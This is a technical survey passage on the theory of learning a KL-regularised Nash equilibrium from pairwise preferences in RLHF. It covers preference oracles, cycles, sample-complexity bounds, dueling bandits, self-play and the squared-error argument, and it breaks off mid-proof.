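# Learning a regularised Nash equilibrium from pairwise preferences: how much data it takes and which algorithms are proven to work

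## What is being learned, and when is it learned efficiently?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method for adjusting a language model to people's preferences. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a training procedure then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that annotators find comparing answers easier than giving absolute scores. The standard procedure converts the comparisons into a reward, a single number for each answer, and trains the model to produce answers with high rewards.

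A newer line of theory does not use a reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which two players each propose an answer and a judge picks the winner, and it takes the equilibrium of that game as the goal of training. Theorists then have to establish how many comparisons a learner needs to get close to the equilibrium, and which algorithms provably do so.

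### Prompts, responses and the preference oracle

A prompt x comes from a fixed distribution, and a response a is a complete answer to it. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A language model is a policy because it samples its answers. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

In this theory, the judge is a preference oracle that takes a prompt x and two responses a and b, and answers "a is better" with probability P(x, a, b) and "b is better" otherwise. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines the oracle this way and leaves open whether the judge is one person, a population or another model. The only structural requirement is that P(x, a, b) + P(x, b, a) = 1, so any response beats itself with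 probability 1/2. The learner never observes P, only the oracle's answers, and each answer carries little information. For a pair near 50–50, it takes about 100 repeated questions to estimate P with a standard error of 0.05. There are also far too many pairs to ask about each one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁴⁷ different responses of 100 tokens, so the learner has to generalise from some pairs to others.

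The Bradley-Terry model makes this easier by assuming that a reward R exists with

P(x, a, b) = σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A general preference model drops the assumption and allows any P that satisfies the sum rule, so it can represent cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom has a consistent ranking of three responses. From best to worst, the rankings are C, A, B for the first person, B, C, A for the second, and A, B, C for the third. If one of the three is chosen at random as the judge, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. If a reward produced these probabilities, R(A) − R(B), R(B) − R(C) and R(C) − R(A) would each have to equal ln 2, since σ(ln 2) = 2/3. Their sum would then be 3 ln 2, but the three differences always add up to zero, so no such reward exists.

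When no reward function fits the preferences exactly, training can still find the closest fit, but Munos and colleagues prove that this fit depends on which policy generated the comparisons. Two teams who question the same population about different samples of answers can therefore learn different rewards, even with unlimited data. A general preference model avoids this problem in principle, because P(x, a, b) does not depend on how the answers were sampled. With finite data, the model will still be more accurate where there are more comparisons.

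How often real preferences depart from Bradley-Terry is less clear. Ye and colleagues cite psychological evidence of intransitive choice and add that learned Bradley-Terry models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice. The accuracy figure is weak evidence by itself, because a judge whose choices are close to 50–50 also lowers accuracy, even without cycles. In a more informative comparison, they trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same starting model on the same data. On the reasoning part of a public test set, the preference model scored 94.8% against the reward model's 87.8% with an 8-billion-parameter base, and 80.7% against 74.2% with a 2-billion-parameter base. In the other categories, the two were within two points of each other. This favours models that read both responses together, but it does not show that the gain comes from cycles.

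### The game and its equilibrium

Let P(π₁ beats π₂) be the probability that the judge prefers a response from π₁ to one from π₂, averaged over prompts. The value of the game is

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − KL(π₁‖π₀)/η + KL(π₂‖π₀)/η.

The first player picks π₁ to make J large and the second picks π₂ to make it small. KL(π‖π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. Each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy; the second player's term has a plus sign because that player wants J low. A small η makes distance expensive and holds both players close to π₀, while a large η leaves almost nothing but the contest. (Munos and colleagues write τ for 1/η.)

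The penalty keeps the learned policy near π₀, which is useful because a preference model fitted to answers from π₀ is reliable near π₀ and often poor elsewhere. Developers may also want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. In addition, the penalty keeps the solution random, which suits a system that generates text by sampling.

A best response to a policy is the opponent's choice that does most damage to it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies each of which is a best response to the other. To find the value at equilibrium, swap the two policies and add: the win probabilities sum to 1 and the penalties cancel, so

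J(π₁, π₂) + J(π₂, π₁) = 1, and in particular J(π, π) = 1/2.

The first player therefore cannot guarantee itself more than 1/2, because the opponent can always copy its policy. Likewise, the second player cannot guarantee to hold J below 1/2, because the first player can copy its policy. The minimax theorem makes the two guarantees equal in a game of this kind, so both must be 1/2.

Both players also have the same policy at equilibrium. The KL terms make J strictly concave in π₁ and strictly convex in π₂ (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026), so every policy has exactly one best response. Suppose the pair (π, π′) is an equilibrium. By symmetry, (π′, π) is one too. In a constant-sum game, combining the first player's policy from one equilibrium with the second player's policy from another also gives an equilibrium, so (π′, π′) is an equilibrium. Then π and π′ are both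 best responses to π′, so they must be equal. The same reasoning rules out a second equilibrium elsewhere. Munos and colleagues prove existence and uniqueness for the regularised game, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the antisymmetry to show that a policy that is a best response to itself for one player is also a best response to itself for the other. Economists call this equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium. Without the KL penalty, it is called a "von Neumann winner" or "minimax winner" and need not be unique.

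Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium suits a divided population better than a policy that maximises a fitted reward. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size create a cycle among three responses. The equilibrium gives each response a probability near 1/3, and these probabilities change only slightly when the group sizes do. The reward-maximising policy always gives the same response, and switches abruptly to another when the group sizes change enough. This contrast holds when neither problem includes a KL penalty. With the penalty, which RLHF also uses, the reward-based policy changes smoothly too, and how far the two solutions differ depends on η.

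### Probabilities or log-odds as the payoff

The first version of Ye and colleagues' paper used the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), in the payoff instead of P(x, a, b), with the same penalties. Swapping the responses flips the sign of the log-odds, so J(π₁, π₂) and J(π₂, π₁) sum to 0 and the equilibrium value is 0 rather than 1/2.

This convention has one attractive property. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds are exactly R(x, a) − R(x, b), and J becomes

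[average reward of π₁ − KL(π₁‖π₀)/η] − [average reward of π₂ − KL(π₂‖π₀)/η].

Each bracket depends on only one player's policy, so the game separates into two copies of the ordinary RLHF problem. A policy that falls short of the equilibrium value by at most ε therefore has a penalised reward within ε of the best possible.

When the payoff is a probability, σ is applied to the difference in rewards, and the split fails. Reward and win rate can then rank policies differently even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues show this with three responses whose rewards are 0, ln 9 and ln 2. They require a policy to give the first response twice the probability of the second, a constraint that stands in for a strong penalty. A policy that mixes the first two responses in that ratio earns an average reward of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third earns 0.69 but beats the mixture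 with probability 50/99.

Log-odds also have a disadvantage. Their magnitude grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so the proofs have to assume that they lie between −B and B, and the guaranteed estimation error grows roughly as e²ᴮ. With B = 5, which allows probabilities up to 0.993, the bound on the summed squared error is about 45,000 times larger than the corresponding bound for probabilities. Part of this increase comes from the change of units, since a tiny error in a probability near 1 is a large error in log-odds.

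The revised version of Ye and colleagues' paper and the work of Wu and colleagues both use probabilities as payoffs, so the equilibrium value is 1/2. Ye and colleagues say they chose this payoff mostly for historical reasons and that their analysis carries over to log-odds with small changes.

### Measuring how far a policy falls short

The best-response gap of a policy π is

Δ(π) = 1/2 − min over π′ of J(π, π′).

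The gap is zero at the equilibrium policy and positive everywhere else. In the A–B–C cycle with a uniform reference policy π₀ and η = 10, the equilibrium is the uniform policy, because each response beats it half the time and no opponent gains by moving away from π₀. Suppose a policy instead answers A almost every time. Its best-responding opponent answers C about 82% of the time and wins about 63% of comparisons. The policy's value is its win rate of 0.369, minus 0.110 for its own distance from π₀, plus 0.054 for the opponent's distance, which gives 0.313. The equilibrium's value is 0.5, so the gap is 0.187, and more than half of it comes from the policy's own penalty.

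A gap of at most ε has a concrete meaning once one rearranges the inequality: for every rival π′,

P(π beats π′) ≥ 1/2 − ε + [KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π′‖π₀)]/η.

So π wins at least 1/2 − ε of comparisons against any rival that stays at least as close to the reference policy as π does. A rival that strays further may win more often, but the difference in penalties limits how much more. Ye and colleagues state that when η is so large that the penalties are negligible, π wins at least 1/2 − ε of comparisons against any rival.

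Much of game theory instead measures a pair of policies by the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In an asymmetric game, making this gap small would mean training two good policies. Ye and colleagues observe that one policy is enough here because the game is symmetric. If a policy has a best-response gap of at most ε, using it for both players gives a duality gap of at most 2ε. A developer deploys only one model anyway, and the guarantee already covers every possible opponent, so a second equilibrium policy would add nothing.

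The second player can therefore do a different job. In Ye and colleagues' online algorithm, the first player, called the "main agent", pursues the equilibrium, while the second, called the "enhancer", generates informative comparisons. The enhancer can be a poor policy for the game without harming the result, because nobody deploys it.

### Planning and learning

"Finding the Nash equilibrium" can refer to two problems. In planning, P is given and the task is to compute the equilibrium. In learning, P is unknown and the learner has to estimate it from the oracle's answers. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm for the two-player formulation as planning, and the description fits the theorem that Munos and colleagues prove for their algorithm, Nash-MD. The theorem bounds the number of update steps, each of which uses exact preference probabilities. Their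 full pipeline first trains a preference model on data, but the theorem assumes that this model is correct. A rate of 1/T in update steps is therefore a different kind of claim from a rate of 1/n in comparisons, and a good planning algorithm run on a bad estimate of P converges to the equilibrium of the estimated game rather than the true one.

The statistical papers make the opposite simplification. Ye and colleagues count only the comparisons and assume a "Nash equilibrium oracle", a procedure that returns the equilibrium policy for any preference model it receives. Their experiments approximate the oracle. A method can need few comparisons and still be impossible to run on a language model.

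The learner fits P from a class of candidate models, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate that makes the recorded answers most probable. Most of the theorems make two assumptions about the class. The first, realisability, is that the class contains the true P. A Bradley-Terry class violates this whenever the true preferences contain a cycle, and then no amount of data can correct the estimate. The second is that the class is finite, with N members, so that a proof can bound the chance that any wrong candidate fits the data by luck. For one candidate, that chance falls exponentially with the number of informative comparisons, so the number needed to rule out all the wrong candidates grows with log N rather than N. Going from a million candidates to a billion raises log N only from 13.8 to 20.7. Real neural networks form infinite classes, but Wu and colleagues and Ye and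 colleagues both handle this with a standard reduction, in which a finite set of models approximates every member of the class closely enough. Because assuming a finite class only simplifies the presentation, realisability is the substantive assumption, and it is much harder to check.

The learner can get comparisons from a fixed dataset (the offline setting) or by repeated querying (the online setting). In the offline setting, the dataset contains pairs of responses sampled from certain behaviour policies, along with the recorded preferences, and the learner can't request more. The dataset may contain too few of the responses that the equilibrium policy and its strongest opponents are likely to produce. In the online setting, the learner chooses the policies that generate each new pair, so it can collect the missing data if its way of choosing policies leads it to those responses. Ye and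 colleagues study a batched version with T rounds of m comparisons each, for a total of mT, because retraining a language model after every comparison would be impractical.

### From regret to a number of comparisons

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that suffices for a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner counts as efficient if this number grows polynomially in 1/ε, grows only logarithmically in N and 1/δ, and does not depend directly on the number of possible responses. The number also depends on a separate factor for the difficulty of the particular problem, which measures the coverage of a fixed dataset or how hard it is to explore online.

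Results for online learning often come as a regret bound. Regret adds up the gaps of the policies used in all T rounds:

Regret(T) = Δ(π̂₁) + Δ(π̂₂) + … + Δ(π̂_T), where π̂_t is the main policy in round t.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) calls this quantity regularised best-response regret. It includes only the main policy's gap, so in Wu and colleagues' algorithm it excludes the gap of π₀, the policy that generates the other response in each pair.

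Dividing a regret bound by T bounds the average gap, Regret(T)/T, and so gives a sample complexity. At least one of the T policies has a gap no larger than this average. Identifying it takes extra evaluation, and Ye and colleagues' algorithm ends by picking the best policy on a validation set. An even mixture of all T policies avoids the choice. Its gap is also no larger than the average, because J is concave in the first player's policy, which makes the gap convex in that policy. The mixture is awkward in practice, because the developer would have to store T language models and draw one at random for each prompt.

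With one comparison per round, regret of order √T gives an average gap of order 1/√T, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Regret of order log T gives an average gap of order (log T)/T, so about 1/ε comparisons suffice, up to a logarithmic factor. A good final policy does not imply low regret, because a learner that tries terrible policies in every round and returns an excellent one at the end can still have regret proportional to T.

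For the regularised game, Ye and colleagues' 2024 results correspond to regret of order √T and a sample size of order 1/ε². Wu and colleagues prove regret of order log T online and a sample size of order 1/ε for a fixed dataset with adequate coverage. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that means 100 samples instead of 10,000. However, the constants can be large. Wu and colleagues' online bound contains a factor of exp(η), which is about 22,000 at η = 10.

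## How many comparisons does the game need without regularisation?

Without the KL penalty, the best-response gap is

Δ(π) = 1/2 − min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Theorists studied the unregularised game first. Their algorithms need on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, and a short argument about coin flips shows that no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case.

### The von Neumann winner

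A policy with zero gap in this game is a von Neumann winner, meaning it wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) made finding such a policy the goal in dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins. Most earlier work had assumed a Condorcet winner, a single action that beats every other. The A–B–C cycle has no Condorcet winner, but the minimax theorem guarantees a von Neumann winner for any preferences, as long as the policy may randomise.

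Dudík and colleagues tested how often the older assumption of a Condorcet winner fails by sampling sets of search-engine ranking functions from a collection of 136 and comparing the functions using simulated clicks. The share of sets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the sets grew. The cycles were small, though, and no von Neumann winner among more than a million preference matrices randomised over more than five rankers. The vast majority used one or three. The clicks came from a model of a user browsing for general information, so this is only indirect evidence about human preferences.

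The von Neumann winner is also robust to duplicates. If someone adds an exact copy of A to the cycle, the two copies can share A's probability of 1/3 and nothing else changes. Rules that score a response by how many others it beats, or by its average win rate against the others, can pick a different winner when the copy is added. This matters for any large set of responses, because many will be near-copies.

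### Learning the winner from duels

In each round of the contextual problem, the learner sees a context, which corresponds to a prompt, then picks two of K possible responses and observes which one wins. It starts with a finite collection Π of policies, each of which assigns one response to every prompt, and looks for a mixture of them that beats or ties every policy in Π.

Dudík and colleagues' simplest algorithm runs two copies of an existing bandit algorithm, Exp4.P, against each other. Each copy picks a response, and the copy whose response is preferred receives +1 while the other receives −1. Exp4.P guarantees that its total reward over T rounds is at most R below that of the best fixed policy. This holds even if an adversary chooses the rewards, which is necessary here because each copy's opponent keeps changing.

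Two applications of the guarantee produce an approximate von Neumann winner. The first copy could have tied overall by playing the second copy's average policy throughout, so its total reward is at least −R. The second copy could not have gained more than R by switching to any fixed policy. Therefore the average of the first copy's policies loses to no fixed policy by more than 2R/T per round. For Exp4.P, R is of order √(KT ln(|Π|/δ)), which gives a sample complexity of order

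K ln(|Π|/δ)/ε².

With 10 responses, a billion policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 24,000 comparisons before constants. (Dudík and colleagues score outcomes from −1 to 1, so their ε corresponds to a shortfall of ε/2 in win probability.)

Exp4.P needs a reasonable number of comparisons but too much computation when Π is large. Its time and memory are proportional to |Π|, so with a billion policies it has a billion entries to update. Two other algorithms avoid this by assuming a classification oracle, a procedure that takes a loss for each response to each prompt and finds the policy in Π with the lowest total loss. They collect comparisons between uniformly random pairs, estimate how every policy would fare against every other, and solve the estimated game. If every estimated payoff is within ε′ of the truth, an exact solution of the estimated game is within 2ε′ of a von Neumann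 winner.

Uniform sampling raises the number of comparisons to order K² ln(|Π|/δ)/ε², or about 240,000 in the same example. It also raises online regret from order √T to order T^(2/3), because the learner spends an initial block of rounds on random pairs before using what it has learned. The number of oracle calls, each of which amounts to training a classifier, is polynomial but very large. Ignoring constants, one algorithm needs about 240 billion calls in the example and the other needs a trillion.

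The factor K makes all three guarantees useless for language models, which have far too many possible responses. The factor appears because Dudík and colleagues assume nothing about P beyond the sum rule, so a comparison between two responses carries no information about any third response, however similar. The learner needs a restriction on P itself, such as the assumption that P belongs to a known class of preference models (realisability). Limiting the set of policies doesn't help.

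### Reusing algorithms that learn from rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, add such a class and allow decisions that take several steps. An episode is a sequence of H states and actions, and the judge compares two complete episodes. They convert each preference problem into one that existing reinforcement learning algorithms solve.

When a reward generates the preferences, an interface can be placed between a standard algorithm and the judge. The interface keeps the set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of an episode, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better the episode is than a fixed baseline episode. If they agree, the interface returns that difference without a new comparison. Otherwise, the judge compares the two episodes repeatedly. The interface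 then converts the fraction of wins into a reward difference by inverting σ and discards the functions that no longer fit.

The resulting rewards contain small errors, so the method needs an algorithm that tolerates them. If the algorithm tolerates an error of up to g in every reward, the method takes the same number of episodes as it would with true rewards, plus on the order of d²/(α²g²) comparisons. Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, which limits how often the remaining functions can disagree, and α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. The number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

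A small slope can mean that many comparisons are needed. For the logistic function with reward differences up to 5, the smallest slope α is about 0.0066, so 1/α² is about 22,600. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace this worst-case value.

They also prove that some such condition on σ is necessary. Suppose a judge always prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. One action, the gamble, leads to outcome 1 or outcome 3 with equal probability, and another, the safe action, always leads to outcome 2. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the three outcomes fit these preferences perfectly and give the safe action the higher expected reward. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit just as well but give the gamble the higher expected reward, and no amount of comparison data can show which rewards are correct. The preference game avoids this ambiguity because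 it depends only on how often each action beats the other. Here each wins half the time, so both are von Neumann winners.

### General preferences as a game between two copies

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues build a game from two independent copies of the environment. Each player's actions affect only its own copy, and the payoff is the probability that the judge prefers the first player's episode to the second's. This is a factored Markov game because the players interact only through the payoff.

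Each player must use a restricted policy, which depends only on what has happened in that player's own copy. Without this restriction, a player could respond to its opponent's episode as it unfolds, which a deployed policy cannot do. When both players use restricted policies, both policies in any Nash equilibrium are von Neumann winners of the original problem.

If the judge looks only at the final state, such as how clean a kitchen ends up, the game becomes a pair of adversarial decision processes. These are reinforcement learning problems in which the environment stays the same but an adversary may change the rewards in every episode. One learning algorithm runs in each process. At the end of an episode, one algorithm receives the judge's yes-or-no answer as its reward, and the other receives the opposite. As with Exp4.P, low regret for both algorithms implies an approximate von Neumann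 winner.

The number of comparisons depends on how good the available algorithms are. When the S states and A actions are few enough to list, on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes suffice, with one comparison each. When the environment has a linear structure with d features, the best algorithm Wang and colleagues could use had regret of order T^(6/7), which gives a bound of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ episodes. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 128, compared with 4 in the first case. The exponent 7 comes from the algorithm available in 2023, and Wang and colleagues do not show that the problem requires it.

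When the judge may consider the whole episode, they adapt an optimistic maximum-likelihood algorithm, which keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one and plans with a favourable member of that set. Its sample complexity has one term for learning how the environment behaves and another for learning the preferences. The second is of order

d log N/ε²,

where N is the number of candidate preference models and d is the eluder dimension of their class. In text generation, each token simply extends the text, so the environment holds no surprises and only this term should matter.

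The final-state method would be useless for language models, although it formally applies, because the final state is the complete response and S would count every possible text. The optimistic algorithm replaces that count with d log N and does not assume transitivity. However, Wang and colleagues claim efficient computation only for the final-state method, in the tabular and linear cases, and not for the optimistic algorithm. Ye and colleagues' 2024 bounds for the regularised game have the same 1/ε² order, so theorists had not yet shown a statistical benefit from the KL penalty.

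### Self-play with preference scores

All of these methods train two players, but Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one is enough. If two players start with the same policy and use the same no-regret algorithm, the symmetry of the game means they face the same losses and make the same update in every round, so their policies stay identical. A single policy playing against itself therefore gives the same result. If the algorithm's regret after T updates is R, the average policy has a duality gap of at most 2R/T.

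For single responses, the update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After T updates, the gap is at most 8√(ln K/T), where K is the number of possible responses. Because the bound depends on K only through its logarithm, it falls to 0.1 after about 6.6 million updates even for 10⁴⁴⁷ responses, where ln K is about 1,030.

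However, T counts updates here, and each update uses much more information than a single comparison. The oracle returns the exact score 2P − 1, where P is the preference probability, rather than a yes-or-no answer. The update also uses the average score of every response against the current policy. With exact scores and no prompts, querying each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs once would determine the entire game. Any remaining error would come from computation, so the bound is closer to a planning result than to a sample complexity bound.

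In practice a learned preference model would supply the scores, and Swamy and colleagues leave the handling of its errors for future work.

A version that queries only one score per round is also proven to reach a gap of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. It requires a finite set of policies, and the stated order omits a factor that grows with the number of policies. The proof only needs each score estimate to be correct on average. A verdict of +1 or −1 has the right average, so the proof should also work with yes-or-no answers. The stronger feedback therefore mainly removes the dependence on the number of policies.

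The experiments used small choice problems and simulated robots rather than language models. With three options in a preference cycle, self-play came very close to the von Neumann winner for a range of group sizes, while training on a continually updated reward model typically ended at a single option. With randomly flipped preference labels, self-play did as well as reward-model training in some robot tasks and noticeably worse in others. A fitted reward model can average out noise in individual labels better than self-play on raw labels can.

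### Why 1/ε² is the lower bound

Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, a and b, and the judge prefers a with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Learning which probability is correct means telling two slightly biased coins apart.

If a policy plays a with probability p, its gap is (1 − p)ε in the first world and pε in the second. The two gaps add up to ε for every p, so randomising cannot make both small, and the learner has to find out which world it is in.

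After n flips, the fraction of heads has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), while the two coins' probabilities of heads differ by 2ε, so the error is small compared with the difference only when n is well above 1/ε². Choosing the response that won more often is right with 95% probability after about 6,800 comparisons at ε = 0.01, and after about 680,000 at ε = 0.001.

No cleverer method does better, because the flips are too similar in the two worlds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between single flips of the two coins is about 8ε², and it adds up over flips. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event after n flips differs between the worlds by at most about 2ε√n. The learner's average p therefore differs between the worlds by at most the same amount, so its expected gaps in the two worlds sum to at least ε(1 − 2ε√n). With n = 1/(16ε²), the sum is at least ε/2, so the expected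 gap is at least ε/4 in at least one world.

The same calculation gives the lower bound on regret. With ε = 1/(4√T), the learner cannot reliably distinguish the two worlds even after T rounds, so in every round its expected gaps in the two worlds sum to at least about ε/2. Over T rounds this adds up to at least about √T/8, so the regret in one of the worlds is at least about √T/16. The argument establishes the dependence on ε and T but doesn't show that factors such as K or log N are necessary.

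Some older results appear to beat the √T bound because they fix the problem before letting T grow. When a utility generates the preferences, the algorithm in *Factored Bandits* (2018) has regret that grows like log T divided by the gaps between actions. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) proves a lower bound of order log T for a different target, the action that beats the most others. Swamy and colleagues show that self-play reaches a gap of order 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor, when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin. These results don't contradict the √T bound, in which the margin shrinks as T grows.

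A clear winner helps because small estimation errors don't change which response is best, whereas in a cycle they shift the equilibrium. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and the learner's only error is to estimate B's chance against C as 0.73. The von Neumann winner of the estimated game plays A with probability 0.365 and B and C with probability 0.317 each. Against an opponent that always answers C, this policy wins with probability 0.4905, almost 0.01 below the 0.5 that the true von Neumann winner guarantees. Halving the estimation error roughly halves this gap. Estimates from n comparisons have errors of order 1/√n, so a learner that plays the equilibrium of its estimates still needs about 1/ε² comparisons to reach a gap of ε here, even though the problem is fixed and every preference is strong. With a KL penalty of fixed strength, the gap instead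 shrinks with the square of the error when the error is small, which makes faster rates possible.

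## Why does regularisation reduce the number of comparisons needed?

Without a penalty, the best-response policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so a tiny error in the estimated preferences can change it a lot. With the KL penalty, the policy changes smoothly, so a small estimation error changes it only slightly. A small change from the optimum lowers the objective very little, so the gap to the optimum shrinks with the square of the error. Estimation errors fall like 1/√n, so their squares fall like 1/n, and the number of comparisons needed to reach a gap of ε drops from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

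### The equilibrium formula

Fix a prompt and an opponent's policy π′, and let u(a) be the probability that response a beats an answer from π′. The opponent's own penalty is a constant here, so the player chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a)·u(a) − KL(π‖π₀)/η.

Consider the policy

q(a) = π₀(a)·exp(η·u(a))/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a)·exp(η·u(a)).

Solving this for u(a) and substituting turns the objective into

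(log Z)/η − KL(π‖q)/η.

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = q. So q is the unique best response, and any other policy π scores lower by KL(π‖q)/η. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) states this identity as a lemma, and the proofs below use it repeatedly.

At equilibrium the policy is a best response to itself, so it satisfies

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(η·P(a beats π)).

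*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition in logarithms. Up to a constant, the log-probability of each response is its reference log-probability plus η times its win rate. In ordinary RLHF a fixed reward replaces the win rate, so the formula gives the policy π directly. In the game the win rate itself depends on π, so π appears on both sides and one still has to solve for it.

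The formula also gives a second proof that the equilibrium is unique, which will be useful below. Suppose π and ρ both satisfy it, and let δ(a) = π(a) − ρ(a). Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log(π(a)/ρ(a)) = η·Σ_b P(a, b)·δ(b) + constant.

Multiplying both sides by δ(a) and summing over a turns the left side into KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π). On the right, the constant drops out because δ sums to zero, which leaves η times the double sum of δ(a)·P(a, b)·δ(b). Since P(a, b) + P(b, a) = 1, pairing each term with the one that has a and b swapped shows that the double sum is half the square of Σ δ(a), which is zero. Both KL divergences must then be zero, so π = ρ. The proof uses the sum rule and a finite η, but does not require transitivity.

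### A worked cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and η = 1. The win rates against a policy π are

P(A beats π) = 0.5 + 0.4·(π(B) − π(C)),
P(B beats π) = 0.5 + 0.4·(π(C) − π(A)),
P(C beats π) = 0.5 + 0.4·(π(A) − π(B)).

Start with π = π₀. The win rates are 0.58, 0.30 and 0.62, so the unnormalised weights are 0.6·e^0.58 = 1.072, 0.3·e^0.30 = 0.405 and 0.1·e^0.62 = 0.186. Dividing by their total, 1.662, gives the next policy. Repeating the calculation gives:

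| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.244 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.244 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.246 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.246 | 0.118 |

At the solution, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 29% and C wins 66%. C does best because it beats A, the most common response, and its probability rises by 18% relative to the reference policy. B loses to A, and its probability falls by 18%. Without regularisation, the equilibrium would give each response a probability of 1/3, whatever the reference policy.

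Raising η moves the solution towards that uniform policy, from (0.461, 0.213, 0.327) at η = 10 to (0.343, 0.319, 0.338) at η = 100. The simple iteration doesn't find these values, because at η = 10 each step moves further from the solution. The equations have to be solved another way. Wu and colleagues report that the iteration converged in small simulations with η between 1 and 3.

### How far the equilibrium can move from the reference policy

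Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so exp(η·u(a)) lies between 1 and e^η. Z is an average of these numbers, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(−η) ≤ π(a)/π₀(a) ≤ e^η

for every response. The bound holds for the equilibrium and for every best response, under the true preferences or the estimated ones. In the worked cycle it allows ratios from 0.37 to 2.72, while the actual ratios run from 0.82 to 1.18. A ratio can only come close to e^η if one response wins almost always and nearly everything else that π₀ produces loses almost always.

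Wu and colleagues argue that earlier work had largely overlooked this property. Because of it, comparisons between answers from π₀ carry information about every policy the learner might need. If the fitted model has a mean squared error of s² on pairs from π₀, its mean squared error on pairs from any two candidate policies is at most e^(2η)·s². Without the penalty, the best policy might always give an answer that π₀ produces one time in a million, and even a large sample from π₀ could contain no comparisons involving that answer.

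The faster rate comes from squaring the error. The bounded ratio isn't enough by itself, because a gap proportional to e^(2η) times the error would still need about 1/ε² comparisons.

### The origin in problems with a reward

Theorists found the squared error first in ordinary RLHF, where there is no opponent. Zhao, Ye and colleagues introduced the technique in 2024 in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Suppose the learner has an estimate R̂ of the true reward R and plays the policy π̂ that is optimal for R̂. By the identity above, its loss is KL(π̂‖π*)/η, where π* is the optimal policy for R. Both policies are exponential reweightings of π₀, and for such policies the KL divergence is exactly the second-order remainder in a Taylor expansion of log Z. The loss is therefore

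(η/2)·Var(R̂ − R),

where the variance is taken under a policy between π̂ and π*. There is no linear term. Wu and colleagues prove a slightly looser version, with η instead of η/2 and the mean squared error instead of the variance, and credit the argument to that 2024 paper.

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the variance, so the formula doesn't depend on that constant. This is convenient because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards and can't determine the constant.

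According to Wu and colleagues, two 2025 papers extended the idea. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves a regret bound of order log T. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* proves that about 1/ε samples suffice when a fixed dataset covers the optimal policy. All these results assume either that the learner observes rewards or that the Bradley-Terry model holds, so they don't apply to cyclic preferences.

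A game is harder because the score of a response depends on the opponent. An error in the preference model changes the scores directly and also changes the policy that the learner expects to face. The proof has to show that this second change doesn't reintroduce a term linear in the error.

### The squared-error bound

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, by Lee, Hong and colleagues, contains a proof that accounts for the opponent in a few lines. The proof is simplest when there is a single prompt and the payoffs are preference probabilities.

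Let P̂ be the fitted model, π̂ its equilibrium policy, and π̃ the best response to π̂ under the true preferences P. Let J and Ĵ be the values of the true and fitted games. The best-response gap is X = 1/2 − J(π̂, π̃).

In the fitted game, π̂ guarantees at least 1/2 against every opponent, including π̃. So 1/2 ≤ Ĵ(π̂, π̃), and

X ≤ Ĵ(π̂, π̃) − J(π̂, π̃).

The same two policies appear in both values, so the penalties cancel and only the error in the preference probabilities remains. Let v(b) be the error in the estimated probability that π̂ beats response b. Then

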